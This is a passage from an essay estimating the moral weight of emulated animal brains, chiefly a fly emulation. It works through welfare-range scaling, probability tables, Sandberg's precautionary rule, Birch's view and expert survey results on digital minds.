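| Exponent of 0.5 | 22 | 22 | 35 | 17,000 |
| Exponent of 0.188 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 39 |
| Threshold at 10 million neurons | Both zero | From 0 to 1 | No change | From 0 to 1 |

With a threshold between the fly and the mouse, an emulated mouse would count as much as a person, while emulated flies would not count at all, however many researchers ran.

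The scaling rule also determines which use of a computer carries more moral weight. If every simulated neuron takes about the same amount of computation, a machine that can run one mouse emulation can run 500 fly emulations at the same speed. With an exponent of 0.188, the flies together have about 155 times the weight of the mouse. Someone who accepts a low exponent should therefore worry at least as much about huge numbers of small emulations as about the first mouse emulation.

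### Calculating the weight of one fly emulation

Suppose someone makes an accurate emulation of a fly's brain. We get its expected weight per second by multiplying the usual four factors by the probability that an accurate emulation can feel at all if the original brain does.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise how likely it is that some brain simulations could in principle have experiences. The median answer was 88%. This is better used as a high estimate than a middle one, because Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible, and because the claim that some simulation could in principle have experiences is weaker than the claim that this one does.

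| | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that an accurate emulation can feel | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 9 |
| Probability that flies are sentient | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 42 |
| Welfare range | 0.0000016 | 0.0013 | 0.2 | 125,000 |
| Subjective rate | 1/30 | 1 | 10 | 300 |
| Number of subjects | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Product** | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00013 | 2.2 | 41 billion |

The low probability that flies are sentient is Rethink Priorities' minimum for the invertebrates it studied, and the high probability is Duffy's median for bees. The three welfare ranges come from linear scaling, the square root and Grilo's curve, after removing an assumed 40% discount for sentience. The rates are for a computer that runs the fly at 1/30 to ten times normal speed. The three subjects are processors that run independently and compare only their final results. The other numbers are guesses.

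About 7,700 emulated flies have the same moral weight as one person with the middle values, while a single emulated fly outweighs two people with all the high values. The welfare range has by far the largest effect on the result, almost entirely because of the choice of scaling exponent. Doubts about whether software can feel would matter as much only if the probability that an accurate emulation can feel ranged from 0.88 down to about one in 140,000. Some people may be that confident that software can't feel, but disagreement among philosophers makes such confidence hard to justify.

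For someone who is unsure about scaling, the expected value also differs from the middle result. If the three welfare ranges are equally likely, their average is 0.067, because the highest is much larger than the other two. The fly's expected weight is then about 1/150, roughly 50 times the middle result.

The two probabilities may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the right kind of computation is enough for sentience. If it is, flies have a 30% chance of being sentient. If sentience instead needs living cells, they have a 10% chance. The overall probability that flies are sentient is then 20%, and multiplying it by 50% gives 10% for the emulation. The correct answer is 15% (50% of 30%), because the emulation can be sentient only if computation is enough, and in that case flies are more likely to be sentient too.

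An existing model needs a further discount for what it leaves out. If we give a fly emulation running on a desktop computer a 1% chance of preserving whatever makes a real fly feel, the middle result falls to 0.0000013. A thousand of these emulations running for a day would then have as much expected weight as one person has in just under two minutes.

Emulations might be hard to count. Shiller (2026) notes in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that people can clone software, split one run into two, or use the same hardware for several models. He counts AI systems by the roles they fill, so one model that serves as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred systems. An emulated fly running on a desktop computer has no such role, so counting separate runs is probably the best we can do.

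### Traits that evolution keeps together

The calculation treats the emulation's neuron count as if it came from an animal. In animals, neuron counts tend to go with other traits. A mouse has more neurons than a fly, but it also has more connections, a wider range of behaviors and a body to protect, and most of its neurons probably do something useful. If neuron counts are evidence of how much an animal can feel, that may be only because they correlate with these other traits.

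A programmer can make any of these proxies misleading. A few lines of code can add a billion simulated neurons that connect to nothing. Eon's fly can walk without the neurons that make a real fly walk. Brunton's model has a worm's neuron count and a fly's gait, so if weight scales linearly with neuron count, its weight differs about 500-fold depending on which animal we compare it with. Even a proxy that worked perfectly for every animal might fail for emulations.

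Valence may also be present or absent independently of the other traits. If good and bad feelings exist because they help animals learn, they would serve no purpose in a model with fixed synapses. The model might still produce the activity that accompanies pain in a real fly, and we would have to decide whether that activity is pain or only resembles it. Fixed synapses don't rule out pain, since a person who can't form new memories can still be in agony.

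A model copied from an animal may keep some of these links, and we can test which ones. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist quoted by The Transmitter, suggests asking whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour. If it could, we learn nothing about the copied brain from that behaviour. A random network could probably produce walking in a pre-trained body. It is less likely to produce the fly model's response to sugar, which almost always disappeared when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the model's connection strengths.

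We could also score software directly instead of using animal proxies. Shiller gives AI systems between 1 and 3 points for each of five traits, such as stable goals and general intelligence, then squares the total. A system with the lowest score on every trait still gets 11% of the maximum, which would be a very large weight for a simulated fly. But he chose traits that are easy to observe and that make people take a system seriously, and he doesn't claim that the score measures welfare.

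### Treating a copy like the original

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 study of brain emulation with Bostrom, has proposed a rule that avoids most of this arithmetic. He argues that we should assume any emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal, and treat it accordingly. A scientist who would give a mouse a painkiller before an operation should give an emulated mouse the virtual equivalent, which might just mean blocking its pain signals. Sandberg reasons that it is better to be needlessly kind to an unfeeling program than to mistreat one that can suffer.

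In our calculation, adopting Sandberg's rule means setting the first probability to 1, which only doubles the middle result. In practice, the rule would change little for flies, because laboratories already breed and kill them in enormous numbers. It would matter more for mice, because many countries regulate how they are treated in experiments.

Birch's view is similar but depends more on evidence. If an emulation of a sentience candidate shows the same signs that made the animal a candidate, he thinks we should treat the emulation as a candidate too. An accurate fly emulation could qualify, since he counts adult insects as candidates. A worm emulation wouldn't, because he thinks the evidence for *C. elegans* itself is too weak. The case for Eon's fly would be weak for now, because its most lifelike behaviour comes from the controllers in its body.

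Sceptics can object that Sandberg's rule doesn't say how accurate a model must be to count as an emulation. The rule would treat fly simulations on desktop computers as animals if a real connectome is enough, but it would apply to no existing model if the copy must be complete. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants had a more basic doubt, that experience might need a biological substrate or that no kind of computation is enough for it. Others replied that there is no evidence for a biological requirement.

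Sandberg's rule also gives us too little reason to replace animals with emulations. Suppose a mouse has a 90% chance of being sentient and an accurate emulation of it has a 45% chance. Moving a painful experiment from the mouse to the emulation would halve the expected suffering. Someone following the rule would treat the two as equals and see no benefit, unless the emulation's pain were easier to block. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding how to treat an emulation than for deciding whether to use one instead of an animal.

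### What the surveyed experts said

Caviola and Saad's survey provides little help in weighing emulated flies. They asked participants to consider only digital minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human, partly because people disagree about large populations of minds that each have very little welfare capacity. One participant expected simpler systems, with experiences but narrower welfare ranges, to come first and to rival humanity's total welfare capacity within a year or two.

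Participants also forecast the combined welfare capacity of digital minds, assuming that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was that, within five years of the first, digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans. Several comments questioned whether such a total means anything. It isn't obvious that we can compare the welfare of a human and a digital mind even roughly, or that we can add up the capacities of different individuals. The limits of human happiness and suffering are also unclear, which makes the human range an awkward unit.

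Participants also estimated what share of all digital welfare would belong to digital minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity, ten years after the first digital mind. The median estimate was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. One reason for low estimates was that welfare may grow more slowly than computing power, because extra processing might allow finer distinctions without making feelings more intense. Others argued that humans may already have vastly more capacity than insects, so a digital mind could exceed us in the same way.
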